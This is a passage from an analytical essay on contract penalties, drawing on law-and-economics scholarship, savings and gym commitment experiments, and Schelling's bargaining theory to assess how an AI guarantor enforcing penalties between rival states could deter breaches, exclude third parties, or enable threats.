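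A penalty can reveal how reliable a party is because it costs unreliable parties more. Suppose one government has firm control over its agencies and runs a 1% risk of breaking the limit by accident, while another has poor control and runs a 30% risk. Neither gains anything from these accidents, and the agreement is worth 20 to each before any penalties. If a breach has an even chance of being proved, a payment of 60 costs the first government 0.3 on average and the second 9, so both will sign. At 600 the average costs are 3 and 90, and only the well-run government will sign. This is a reason to set the payment above the 60 that the detection formula gives, though anything over about 133 would be enough to keep the badly run government out.

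The economist Oliver Williamson likens commitments of this kind to hostages in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He separates reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, which generally make exchange more efficient, from one-sided efforts to seize an advantage, which are commonly antisocial. He observes that both appear mainly alongside specialised investments that cannot be reversed. North and South's mutual payments are the first kind, and North's threat over the island is the second.

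A hostage works only if the person who gives it would hate to lose it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, as security for a promise. John used the delay to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and could make more. Stephen could not bring himself to do it. Similarly, a government's promise to pay 600 proves little if the government expects to fall before payment is due. A deposit that the guarantor already holds would be better evidence.

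Rivals may gain the most from an outside enforcer. In *States Held Hostage*, Carnegie (2014) argues that international institutions disproportionately benefit the pairs of states that find it hardest to cooperate. Her argument concerns institutions in general, so it supports having an enforcer more than it supports any particular size of penalty.

### Protecting investments

Lake River had to buy its bagging system before it knew how much powder would arrive, and a party in that position may invest too little if it expects to lose part of the benefit later. Edlin and Schwartz show how a penalty can help. In their example, American Airlines orders 100 planes from Boeing but is equally likely to need 150 or 50. Boeing can invest in equipment that saves $100,000 per plane, or $10 million on average.

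If American needs 150 planes, the two companies renegotiate and split the gains equally. Boeing keeps the $10 million it saves on the first 100 planes and half of the $5 million it saves on the rest, or $12.5 million in all. If American needs only 50, ordinary damages leave Boeing with the $5 million it saves on those. Its average return is therefore $8.75 million, so it will turn down a worthwhile $9 million investment. Now suppose American owes a large penalty if it takes fewer than 100 planes. When it needs only 50, it has to pay Boeing to release it, which raises Boeing's return in that case to $7.5 million and its average return to $10 million.

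In this example, the penalty only strengthens Boeing's position in the second negotiation, and nobody pays it. The exact result depends on an equal split and on bargaining that costs nothing, so it shows that a penalty can improve investment, but not that penalties typically do. States that dismantle factories or retrain staff because of a treaty make similar investments.

### Efficient breach

The main economic objection to large penalties is that they can prevent breaches that ought to happen. Posner gives an example in which a breach would cost the victim $12,000 and earn the other party $20,000. That party could compensate the victim in full and still be $8,000 better off, which makes this an *efficient breach*. A penalty of $25,000 would stop it, and the $8,000 gain would be lost.

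He did not think this settled the matter, because competent parties know they may later want to escape the contract and will include a penalty only if its benefits outweigh that risk. This reply is persuasive for possibilities the parties can foresee, but weaker for those they can't. Parties who misjudge the future are a separate problem.

Suppose circumstances change after North and South sign, so that breaking the limit would now gain North 45 while still costing South 30. The two states together would be 15 better off if North broke it. If the payment is 60 and there is an even chance of proving the breach, North expects to pay 30, so it breaks the limit and expects to come out 15 ahead. On average, the payment covers South's loss. If the payment is 600, North expects to pay 300, so it keeps to the limit.

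Parties could avoid the problem by writing an exception for such cases, but Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, points out that providing for every contingency in detail is often too costly or impossible. Damages can substitute for these provisions by leading the parties to behave roughly as a complete contract would have required. A payment of 60 does this for North and South without further negotiation, unlike a payment of 600.

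### When the holder can sell a release

South can release North from the limit for a price, and any price between 30 and 45 leaves both better off. At 37.5, each gains 7.5. Goetz and Scott conclude that a penalty need not prevent an efficient breach, because the holder gains by selling a release. The penalty does change how the surplus is divided. Under a payment of 60, North keeps the whole surplus of 15, but under a payment of 600 it has to share. Economics gives no reason why the surplus should belong to the party that wants to break its promise. Brooks, in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, argues that it would be just as efficient to let the party that received the promise choose between performance and payment.

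The sale can easily fail, however, because South may not know how much North stands to gain. Suppose South thinks the figure is equally likely to be 45 or 100, and can name only one price. If it asks for just under 45, North will certainly accept, and South will make about 15 after bearing its loss of 30. If it asks for just under 100, it has an even chance of making about 70, which is worth 35 on average. South will therefore ask for the higher price. North, whose gain is really 45, will refuse, and the parties will miss out on a joint gain of 15.

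There may also be no time to bargain, because the opportunity or emergency that makes a breach worthwhile may last only a few days. A government may not dare to ask for permission, since its rival would learn that it is thinking of breaking the limit and might inspect it more closely. The rival may find it politically impossible to sell permission for something it has told its public is dangerous. With ten signatories instead of two, each could hold out for most of the surplus. No sale is possible unless the designers let the guarantor accept a release.

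A payment of 60 avoids these difficulties, but it depends on a correct estimate of the loss. Suppose a breach would actually cost South 50. At 60, North still expects to pay only 30, so it breaks the limit for a gain of 45, and the two states together end up 5 worse off. At 600, North has to buy South's permission first, and South won't sell it for less than 50. That is more than North would gain, so the limit holds. The large penalty is therefore better when outsiders are likely to misjudge the loss and the parties bargain easily, while a payment close to L ÷ q is better when the loss is well known and bargaining is hard. Rival states may well have both problems, since they hide their vulnerabilities and negotiate badly.

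### When the holder wants a breach

If a penalty is larger than the loss, the party owed it gains when the other side breaks its promise, and may try to cause the breach. Goetz and Scott illustrate this by varying a 1929 case in which a county ordered a bridge and then cancelled the road that would have led to it. They suppose that the builder had promised to pay $20,000 if it failed to finish. The bridge is now worth only $1,000 to the county, and rising costs mean the builder would lose $15,000 by finishing it. The two could agree to cancel the bridge in return for a payment to the county of between $1,000 and $15,000. But a breach would leave the county $19,000 better off than a finished bridge, so it might demand the bridge and then quietly obstruct the work.

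Goetz and Scott think a court should refuse to enforce the clause when it finds that the holder provoked the breach, but they see no reason to ban penalties altogether without evidence of widespread abuse. *A theory of efficient penalty* contrasts their view with that of Clarkson, Miller and Muris, who argued that the courts' refusal to enforce penalties is efficient. How well Goetz and Scott's approach works depends largely on how easily an enforcer can recognise provocation. An enforcer might fairly easily reconstruct the county's conduct from letters and site records, but would find it much harder to show that South held back technical data so that North would exceed the limit without knowing it.

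The danger is greater than the detection formula suggests. With a penalty of 60, South gains nothing on average from ordinary breaches, because half of them go unproved. But if South provokes a breach, it can collect the evidence in advance. Since its loss is 30, it then gains 30 from a penalty of 60 and 570 from a penalty of 600.

The guarantor could remove South's motive to provoke a breach by paying South only its loss of 30 and destroying the rest of the penalty or giving it to an outsider. North would face the same deterrent. Whoever received the surplus would gain whenever a breach was found, so the guarantor should not keep it. North and South would also have a reason to settle quietly, since South would rather take 40 from North than 30 from the guarantor. Edlin and Schwartz discuss a related problem, in which parties who make a penalty payable to a third party can bribe it to let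 them off, although a third party that wants to be hired again may refuse.

### Whether promisees want such large remedies

Even without provocation, a large penalty exposes both sides to risk. On Forethought's logarithmic measure of utility, if two states have 1,000 units each and one pays the other 600, the payer loses about 0.40 and the recipient gains only about 0.20. With a payment of 60, the loss and the gain are almost equal, at 0.027 and 0.025. So two cautious states that might each break the limit by accident would both prefer to avoid the larger payment, even if each were as likely to receive it as to pay it. They might also take excessive precautions, such as closing harmless laboratories that could be mistaken for forbidden ones.

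Posner dismissed the related worry that penalties make bankruptcies more likely as a "makeweight", because the law does little to stop businesses from taking risks. The worry deserves more weight when the debtor is a state, because a state cannot be liquidated and its collapse would affect many people who never agreed to the penalty.

As Edlin and Schwartz recall, Alan Schwartz argued in 1990 that the preference for supracompensatory remedies is a myth, and that judges who thought they had found such a remedy in a contract were often mistaken. The reasoning in the early economic models resembles that of ordinary insurance. A buyer pays for a more generous remedy through the price, and has no reason to insure a loss of 30 for 600. In *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011), Markovits and Schwartz went further, arguing that a promisee's gross return from a typical contract is the same whatever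 the remedy, and that he nets more under compensatory damages because their transaction costs are lower.

*The Myth of Optimal Expectation Damages* (Arnold, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) disputes the textbook view that damages should equal the promisee's expected gain. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study of bond contracts in which almost none of the charges for early repayment matched that measure, and the parties often chose more. Many parties in bond markets are well advised, so they probably didn't choose higher charges out of ignorance. But a charge for early repayment is close to the price of an option, so it may be weak evidence of how people want to punish a broken promise.

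Schwartz now accepts that parties sometimes have good reasons to set a penalty above the loss, such as when a breach is hard to detect or an investment needs protection. His earlier argument is still a fair objection to the payment of 600, since neither state needs that much insurance, but not to the payment of 60, which only covers the loss on average.

### If the enforcer sees more than a court

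Proponents of an AI guarantor hope that it would establish facts much better than a court can. That would weaken the case for large penalties. If the share of breaches proved rose from one half to nine tenths, the payment needed to cover the full loss on average would fall from 60 to about 33. With certain proof it would be 30, the amount of the loss, so ordinary compensation would be enough.

Parties can improve detection without any AI. *Contracting for Cooperation in Recovery* (Klass, 2007) describes contract terms that require one side to keep records, share information about its performance or permit audits, which improves the other side's chances of recovering for a breach. These duties cost money and expose secrets. A high penalty with little inspection seems cheaper because writing a larger number into a contract costs nothing, but it leads states to spend more on concealment and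 carry more risk, and gives them more to gain from provoking each other.

Better measurement of losses reduces the need to fix damages in advance. Goetz and Scott note that parties would never do so if anyone could establish a victim's full loss, including its idiosyncratic part, at no cost. A guarantor with that ability could charge a small sum for a small breach and a large one for a serious breach, dividing each sum by the probability of proving the breach where detection remained poor. A guarantor that detected breaches well but measured harm badly would still need a fixed sum, though one close to the expected loss.

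States might want to keep fixed sums even if the enforcer can measure losses well. South may not want the enforcer to examine the weaknesses that a breach exposed, and both sides can check a fixed payment more easily than a calculated one. A victim also has a strong reason to exaggerate its losses after a breach. Before a breach, neither state knows whether it will pay or receive the sum, so a state that overstates the harm also raises the amount it might have to pay.

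Payments above the loss would still be useful if the guarantor could detect every breach and measure the loss perfectly. If it could prove every breach, the payment would have to be about 67 to make the badly run government refuse to sign, compared with 133 if it could prove only half. Both figures are well above the loss of 30. Such a large payment would be unnecessary if the guarantor could inspect both governments beforehand and report which of them had its agencies under control.

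## Who is hurt by penalties the parties chose

The case for large penalties depends on the assumptions that the parties can judge what they are agreeing to and that nobody else is harmed. Researchers have tested the first assumption in field experiments where people risked their own money. The second has mostly interested economists who study competition, because a company can use a penalty to stop its customers from leaving for a rival.

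### People who penalise themselves

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports an experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines and 913 people, mostly women who managed a household budget. The bank's marketers encouraged them to plan how they would save for a coming expense, such as school fees, and offered them an ordinary savings account. A random half could also open an account that committed them to regular deposits. Clients who fell three deposits behind lost a sum they had set themselves, which the bank gave to charity. The smallest penalty they could choose was 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals, roughly a day's wage.

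Of the 423 people who received this offer, 114 accepted, and 80% of those chose the smallest penalty. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, in a population that would otherwise have saved about 27. Of those who accepted, 51 completed their plans, but the other 63 (55%) defaulted and lost the penalty, usually without having saved much.

Bad luck does not explain the defaults well. Emergencies would have caused defaults throughout the savings period, but 35 of the 63 clients made no deposit after the opening balance, and only 10 made more than five deposits. Clients could close the account free of charge after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a natural disaster, but nobody did. John thinks many clients chose a penalty too small to change their behaviour.

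Her model shows how this can happen. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 pesos in each of two months and wants something that costs 1,600 and is worth 1,800 to her. If she saves 600 in the first month, she can buy it in the second, which leaves her 800 better off that month than if she had only her wages to spend. But when the time comes to save, she gives later benefits half the weight of present ones. The 800 then counts as only 400 against the 600 she must save, so she would need a penalty of at least 200 to make her save. Beforehand, she expects to give later benefits a weight of 0.7. The 800 would then count as 560, so she thinks a penalty of 40 will be enough. She signs up for that penalty, fails to save and loses the 40.

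Someone who knew her own weakness would choose 200, or not sign up if an emergency might cost her the money anyway. John's data fit this account fairly well. Among people who showed signs of impatience about the present, those who reported more temptation were less likely to sign up, and chose higher penalties when they did.

These savers therefore seem to have hurt themselves by choosing penalties that were too low, and an enforcer that reduced every high penalty would not have helped them. John's comparison of earlier experiments supports this. People who bet money on losing weight staked $143 on average, and only 20% of them won. But 97% of data-entry workers who accepted a contract that penalised low output met their targets, which they had set cautiously. Missing the target cost them half a day's earnings.

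Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied a harder kind of self-control, quitting smoking. They recruited 2,000 smokers in the Philippines and offered 781 of them an account into which they could deposit money for six months. Clients who then passed a urine test for nicotine got the money back, and the others lost it to charity. Only 83 people accepted the offer, and about two thirds of them failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average.

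Even so, the offer helped some people quit. In a surprise test a year after the start, with no deposits at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* cautions that the money may not explain the whole effect, because many clients were also visited regularly by a deposit collector.

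The design of the account also limited the damage. Clients could start with 50 pesos and add more each week, and those who were failing mostly stopped paying in. By the end, they had about a quarter as much at stake as those who succeeded. North and South would put the whole 600 at risk on the day they signed.

The least favorable evidence on self-chosen penalties comes from *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with 1,248 members of an American gym. The researchers set the stake at $80, and members chose whether to receive it unconditionally or only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. About half chose the condition, although it could never earn them more money. Other versions required 8 or 16 visits.

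The researchers then offered a reverse contract that paid $80 only if members stayed below the threshold. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold, and about half of the people who had committed to going more also committed to going less. A member with a self-control problem might want one of these contracts but would be unlikely to want both. Carrera and colleagues attributed much of the demand to errors in judging the contracts' value and to overconfidence.

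Members who took the 12-visit contract were an estimated $18.69 worse off on average, even though it made them exercise more. The estimated losses were $7.91 for the 8-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. These estimates come from a model that measures welfare by people's long-run preferences, a standard not everyone accepts. They also count forfeited money as a loss, although someone else can use it. If that money is counted as a transfer, the contracts did a little good overall, but a subsidy of $1.90 per visit would have produced the same increase in attendance more efficiently.

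### Whether states and firms choose better

The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg described a further difficulty with penalties in two-party contracts in *The Limits of Cognition and the Limits of Contract* (1995). People who sign a contract think hard about the price and the work, because they expect both to matter. They think much less about the consequences of a breach they do not expect to commit, and they tend to be optimistic and to underrate remote risks. Eisenberg therefore wanted courts to review agreed damages after a breach by comparing them with the actual loss. His description fits North and South if they accept a payment of 600 because neither expects to make it.

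The usual reply is that firms and states differ from savers in a bank's trial because they make many agreements and employ lawyers to anticipate breaches. Experience does seem to help. Carrera and colleagues mention that the data-entry workers' choices of contract reflected their self-control problems only after they had used the contracts for a while. Unlike the savers, a state also bargains over the penalty with a party with opposing interests, which gives it a reason to work out what the risk is worth.

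This reply is strong for a loan or a company sale, but weaker for a pact made just before an upheaval that no government has lived through, because nobody can learn from earlier rounds. Even a good record of past behavior is not always enough. The gym members overestimated their attendance even though it was fairly stable from month to month, and showing them their own past visits made little difference. They became more realistic only when the researchers also told them that members of this gym usually overestimate how often they will go. A government's advisers might likewise need to tell it how often other governments have misjudged their own compliance.

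Unlike the savers, who set their penalties too low, governments may accept penalties that are far too large, because a minister who gets credit for signing a treaty may have left office before any payment is due. The experiments give no reason to think that states will set penalties too low. They show that people often accept penalties that make them worse off, so a signature is only moderate evidence that a penalty benefits the party that signed.

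### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought worries about the same problem in its proposed deals over future resources. It cites Russia in the 1990s, which gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people were living through hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who trade away claims on the wealth of an AI-driven economy might make a similar mistake, and might not be able to earn it back by working. Forethought suggests several guardrails against this.

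One safeguard is a rigorous test that people would have to pass before making such a deal. Ideally it would test judgment as well as knowledge of the terms, though Forethought concedes that people would disagree about how strict it should be, as they do over euthanasia. The gym experiment suggests that testing knowledge of the terms would achieve little. When the researchers excluded everyone who had failed an attention or comprehension check or made a plainly inferior choice, the share of members who committed to fewer visits fell only from 31% to 30%. For states, testing forecasts would be more useful, for instance by asking a government how often its agencies had broken earlier limits.

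Forethought would also let an impartial body void a deal that one party had seriously misjudged, given what that party could have known at the time. Losing a fair gamble would not be enough. Courts already release people from contracts for duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgment alone. Forethought would consider much broader grounds. Since the most imprudent people are unlikely to ask for a clause that allows this, it suggests making one compulsory for some deals.

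But it may be hard to tell a misjudgment from regret. John could distinguish mistakes from bad luck only because she had 63 defaults to compare, whereas a guarantor might have a single breach. A state facing a payment of 600 would also have a strong reason to claim that it had not understood the risk. The guarantor could avoid some of these problems by reviewing the deal on a fixed date, before it knew who would owe anything.

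A cap on stakes needs less judgment. Forethought gives the example of a rule that no individual may commit more than 10% of their eventual share of future resources. It proposes the cap for individuals, but the same limit could apply to the bargain between the United States and China. If the winner of 10,000 units hands over 1,000, the two sides end up with 9,000 and 1,001. On Forethought's logarithmic measure, an even chance of either outcome is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and about 5,000 with an even split. Even a small transfer therefore provides much of the insurance. The winner would also gain only 1,000 units by breaking its word, instead of the 5,000 it would gain under an even split, so a smaller penalty could hold it to the deal.

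The figures depend on the logarithmic measure. The cap applies to what a party promises to hand over, not to the penalty for refusing. A low cap on the penalty itself could repeat the savers' mistake by leaving a penalty that hurts the party in breach without changing its behavior.

Forethought's last suggestion is to restrict how people use what they gain from a deal, so that they cannot use it for weapons or for acts that others regard as serious wrongs. Unlike the other guardrails, this one mainly protects people who did not sign the deal. Forethought's general argument for voluntary deals assumes that they hurt nobody else, but penalties can easily hurt people outside the deal.

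### Damages that a rival pays

In 1987 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how two parties can use a penalty to take money from a third. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* work through a simple case. A buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The existing seller, or incumbent, can make it for 1/2. A rival may enter the market later, with a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

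Without a contract, the rival enters whenever its cost is below 1/2, and wins the sale by charging just under 1/2. If its cost is higher, it stays out and the incumbent charges 1. The buyer is therefore equally likely to gain 1/2 or nothing, which averages 1/4.

Now suppose the incumbent offers a contract before anyone knows the rival's cost. The price is 3/4, and the buyer owes damages of 1/2 if it buys elsewhere. The buyer gains 1/4 for certain, so it has no reason to refuse. But it will switch only if the rival's price and the damages total at most 3/4, so the rival cannot charge more than 1/4. The rival therefore enters only if its cost is below 1/4, and the chance of entry falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

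| Average gain | No contract | Contract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Incumbent | 1/4 | 5/16 | +1/16 |
| Rival | 1/8 | 1/32 | −3/32 |
| Total | 5/8 | 19/32 | −1/32 |

The incumbent collects 1/2 in damages in the quarter of cases where the rival enters and earns 1/4 on its own sale in the rest, for an average of 5/16. Together, the two signatories are 1/16 better off, and they could share the gain by lowering the price a little. The rival loses 3/32. Of that, 2/32 goes to the incumbent and 1/32 is wasted, because a quarter of the time the damages keep out a rival that could have made the good for less than the incumbent, by 1/8 on average.

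The incumbent makes a profit of 1/4 on a sale, so the damages are twice what it loses when the buyer leaves. If the damages had equalled that loss, the rival could have charged up to 1/2 and would have entered as often as it does without a contract. All of the harm therefore comes from the damages in excess of the loss. North and South's payment of 60 is also twice the loss, but they need it to be that high because half of all breaches go unproved. The incumbent has no such reason to double the damages, since it would know that its customer had left.

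In Aghion and Bolton's example, a buyer agrees to pay damages for switching suppliers and gets a lower price in return, but the money for that compensation comes from a rival supplier. According to *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism* (Landeo and Spier, 2015), Posner and other Chicago School scholars argued that agreed damages in such contracts can only add value for society. The obvious argument for that view is that a buyer would demand compensation before giving up the chance of a cheaper supplier, but this leaves out the rival's loss.

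The example works only if the rival has some profit to take. If several equally efficient rivals were competing for the sale, their prices would already be close to cost. The example also works only if the signatories don't know the rival's cost. If they knew it, they could set the damages to take nearly all of the rival's profit without keeping it out, which would be just as bad for the rival but would waste nothing.

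### What changes if the signatories can renegotiate

Aghion and Bolton assumed that the signatories never revise their contract, although they would often want to. Suppose the rival has a cost of 0.40 and offers to sell for 0.48. With damages of 0.50, switching would cost the buyer 0.98, so it stays with the incumbent, which earns 0.25. The incumbent would earn more by cutting the damages to 0.26. The buyer would then pay 0.74 in all, slightly less than the contract price, and the incumbent would receive 0.26 without producing anything. A rival that foresees this doesn't need to lower its price to 1/4, and will enter whenever its cost is below 1/2.

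Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone does eliminate Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result returns if the incumbent can invest in cutting its costs. A rival has to undercut the incumbent's cost, so it must charge less when that cost falls. High damages encourage the investment, much as they did for Boeing, because the incumbent benefits from its lower costs even when the buyer leaves. The signatories therefore set the damages higher than would be best for society, and the incumbent may pay for equipment it never uses. The result holds only if the rival has market power and the parties can observe the incumbent's cost but cannot prove it in court.

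Landeo and Spier tested the simpler theory in a laboratory, with groups of three people playing the seller, the buyer and the rival. As the theory predicts, sellers proposed the lowest damages more often when they could renegotiate. Contrary to the theory, they still captured some of the rival's profit. The rivals seem to have kept their prices down because they feared that a buyer who had received a generous contract would resent a greedy offer and stay with the seller.

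Sellers were also more generous than predicted when the contract was final. Kindness probably doesn't explain this, because sellers who could impose a division on the other two players chose the highest damages. The experiment suggests that renegotiation only partly protects outsiders and that people's sense of fairness affects the outcome in both directions.

A guarantor might remove even that partial protection. If it refused to let North and South release each other, their penalties would work like the ones in Aghion and Bolton's original example, and outsiders would have to accept worse terms or stay away.

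### Pacts against a third state

States can make the same kind of contract. Suppose North needs a satellite launch worth 320, which South can provide at a cost of 160. A third state, East, is developing a rocket whose cost could be anything from 0 to 320. North and South agree on a price of 240, and North will owe South 160 if it uses East's rocket instead. These are Aghion and Bolton's figures multiplied by 320. On average, North and South gain 20 between them, East loses 30, and 10 is wasted.

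East has little ground for complaint under the law of treaties. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The launch contract complies with this rule because only North has to pay anything. The rule does not prohibit North and South from making a treaty that leaves East poorer.

Within a country, competition law deals with some contracts of this kind. In 1922, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld an order against restrictive terms in United Shoe Machinery's equipment leases. North, South and East have no competition authority above them. The penalty rule would be a poor substitute, because it protects the party that has to pay, and North is content with the contract.

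In a larger bloc, the signatories may be among the victims. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, analysed the fees that companies charge customers for leaving, in markets where no single customer affects whether a rival enters. They found that an incumbent profits by using these fees to shut out a more efficient rival, however large the rival's advantage, and that banning the fees benefits consumers. The members of a trade or security bloc could be in a similar position. A small state might accept a heavy exit penalty in return for a modest favour because its refusal alone would not bring a better partner into being, but if every member reasons this way, the better partner never appears.

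Forethought's central bargain also excludes outsiders, on a much larger scale, because it splits everything between the United States and China. Forethought reasonably replies that a world with two great powers would be more diverse than a world with one, and would leave more room for moral trade. Other countries might well prefer the bargain to a single winner, but they would have good reason to object if it penalised either power for giving them a share.

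Harm to an outsider is not enough reason to reject a penalty, because many acceptable agreements cause it. If North and South penalise each other for selling missiles to a state planning an attack, the pact harms that state on purpose, and most people would approve. An honest competitor also harms its rivals. The launch contract is different because the penalty of 160 is twice the 80 that South loses when North goes elsewhere, and the excess serves to take money from East. In the missile pact, a high penalty protects the signatories and others from a real danger.

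To tell the two apart, a guarantor would have to know what South would lose if North dealt with East. North and South would both gain by exaggerating that loss, so the guarantor would probably need to hear from East before it agreed to enforce the penalty.

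## How an outside enforcer makes a threat believable, and who gains

The launch contract takes money from East, but North and South are not trying to make East do anything. North's order about the installation, however, is meant to make South give up its island. The order works only if South believes it, and a guarantor could make it believable. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic explanation of how a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his own freedom.

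### The house buyer's bet

Schelling imagines a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $15,000. Any price between those figures would leave both better off than no sale, and each knows that the other would rather give way than lose the deal. The buyer can announce that he will never pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him.

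So the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house, and he shows the bet to the seller. Buying at $17,000 would have gained him $3,000, but with the bet he would lose $2,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains an advantage by making some of his own options worse, and he does not have to lie.

The forfeit has to exceed whatever the buyer could still gain by going over his limit. At a price just above $16,000, that gain is almost $4,000, so a $5,000 forfeit is enough. If the forfeit were only $3,000, the seller could hold out for just under $17,000, and the buyer would pay, since the price and the forfeit together would still come to slightly less than $20,000. He would gain almost nothing, whereas without the bet he might have settled at $18,000 and gained $2,000. A forfeit that is too small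 can hurt the person who chose it, much as small penalties hurt the Philippine savers.

A forfeit that is larger than necessary costs the buyer nothing extra. He pays nothing if the seller gives in, and if she refuses out of spite, he doesn't get the house but keeps his $5,000. Someone who uses a penalty to back a demand therefore has much less reason to keep it small than a state that agrees to pay 600 for breaking a limit, since the state may have to pay after an accident. According to Schelling, a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, and a perfectly reliable enforcer would remove most of that doubt.

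The third party has a reason to cancel the bet, because he receives nothing from it as long as the buyer keeps to his limit. The seller can offer him $200 to cancel, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. He does better by taking the money, which leaves the buyer and seller back where they started. Schelling concludes that a bet of this kind mainly moves the negotiation to someone else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less willing to deal. The buyer could pick someone who lives far away, or make bets with many people. Schelling also imagined institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, and an AI guarantor that refused to cancel anything would be one of these.

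The buyer also needs a legal system that enforces bets. If courts treat gambling debts as void, he can pay $18,000 and ignore the bet, and the seller knows it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that governments have often discouraged an activity by refusing to enforce contracts for it, as they did with gambling and, during Prohibition, with liquor. But this can give enormous power to anyone else who can enforce such contracts or guarantee such goods. Liquor labels had no legal protection under Prohibition, so only the bigger gangs could vouch for what was in the bottle, which helped them build monopolies. A guarantor's refusal to back threats would achieve less if a less scrupulous enforcer were available.

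A party also gains if it can use the enforcer and its opponent cannot. Schelling imagines a society in which some people belong to a cult whose members can never go back on an offer made with the words "cross my heart". A buyer in the cult can make a final offer of $16,000, while a seller outside it can only haggle. If North could use a guarantor and South could not, North would have this advantage in every dispute. If both could use it, the advantage would go to whoever committed first, and the two might bind themselves to incompatible demands.

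### Who can cancel a commitment

The buyer has to make his bet with an outsider, because the seller would release him from it at once. A promise doesn't need an outsider, since the power to release it belongs to the person who receives it.

Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts. Schelling describes this right as the power to make a promise. Great powers largely lack it, because no court can make them pay, and the best argument for a guarantor is that it would give them this power. The power to make a binding promise could even save lives, as in Schelling's example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither of them can find a way to make the promise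 binding.

However, the power to make binding promises can attract threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions a robber whose rich victim has no money on him. The robber cannot gain much unless he can take a hostage while he waits for payment. If a guarantor enforced the victim's promise to pay tomorrow, rich people without cash would be worth robbing. Similarly, North could demand that South lodge a promise with the guarantor to pay tribute every year. Without an enforcer, North would have to renew its threat each time.

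The secret ballot protects voters by taking away a power of this kind, the power to prove how they voted. Without proof, they cannot easily sell their votes, even if they want to. Nobody can effectively threaten them either, since the person making the threat would never know whether they had obeyed. The secrecy has to be mandatory, because a bully could order voters to waive it if it were optional.

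Schelling gives other examples of people who are safer because they cannot comply with a demand. A police officer who writes a car's registration number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver cannot later tear the ticket up, so the driver gains nothing by threatening him. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff in the same way. Being unreachable can also protect people from threats. Schelling suggests that kidnapping would be less profitable if the law immediately confined the victim's friends and relatives, though he admits this may be impractical. A shared guarantor would make it harder to be unreachable. If both states had to read its register to check that the limit was in force, South could not plausibly claim to have missed North's order.

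### A penalty that carries a threat

It is difficult for a guarantor to enforce every penalty that parties choose for themselves and still refuse every threat. Schelling shows why when he describes a firm commitment as an overwhelming penalty that someone voluntarily and visibly attaches to every course of action except the one he has committed himself to. If an enforcer will collect any penalty that a party chooses for itself, that party can commit itself to almost anything, including harming someone else.

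Suppose the guarantor refuses to carry out North's order to destroy the installation, which is worth 50 to each side. North instead deposits 100 with the guarantor. North loses the deposit if South still holds the island at the end of the month and North has not destroyed the installation. The table gives North's result if South keeps the island.

| North's choice | Without the stake | With the stake |
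|---|---|---|
| Destroy the installation | −50 | −50 |
| Leave it standing | 0 | −100 |

South can still ignore the threat if North posts no stake. With the stake, North saves 50 by destroying the installation, and any stake above 50 would also make destroying it the better choice for North. The guarantor only holds the deposit and applies a penalty that North chose for itself.

South now has to choose between the island and the installation. If the island is worth 40 to South, South will give it up to avoid losing the installation, which is worth 50, and nobody loses the 100. North gains even if the island is worth only 10 to North, although the two states together are then 30 worse off.

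The threat works even though the explosion would hurt North as much as South. Schelling illustrated this with a man who threatens to blow his brains out all over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Whether he gets the toast depends on whether the other person believes he has left himself no choice. Schelling was answering the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who had suggested that a plausible threat must hurt the victim more than the person making it.

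The size of the stake each side can put up affects whose threats are believable. In one of Schelling's numerical examples, one player needs a penalty of at least 4 to make his threat believable, while his opponent needs only 3. If the only available penalty is 3.5, only the opponent can make a believable threat. Similarly, a rich state that can deposit 100 with the guarantor could back threats that a poor state could not.

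The strength of the threat also depends on who would receive the money. If North's 100 went to South, South could waive it. North would then have no reason to destroy the installation, and its threat would no longer be believable. If the money went to East, South could pay East a small sum to cancel the arrangement, as the seller does in the story of the house. East would get nothing if North carried out the threat, so it would probably accept, unless North had promised it a share of the island. The threat is strongest when the guarantor would destroy the money, because then nobody has a claim to give up. Destroying any part of a penalty that exceeds the victim's loss is a good way to stop South from provoking breaches of the limit, but a guarantor that destroys forfeited money and has no procedure for releasing a party is also an excellent tool for extortion.

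The penalty rule offers some protection here, although judges did not develop it for this purpose. Suppose North contracts with East to destroy the installation if South keeps the island, and to pay East 100 if North fails to do so. In form, this is a promise to East. An English court would look for East's legitimate interest in having the installation destroyed, and would probably find none that could justify the 100. North's direct order to the guarantor would still fall outside the rule. A guarantor that asked what interest a penalty protects could catch both versions.

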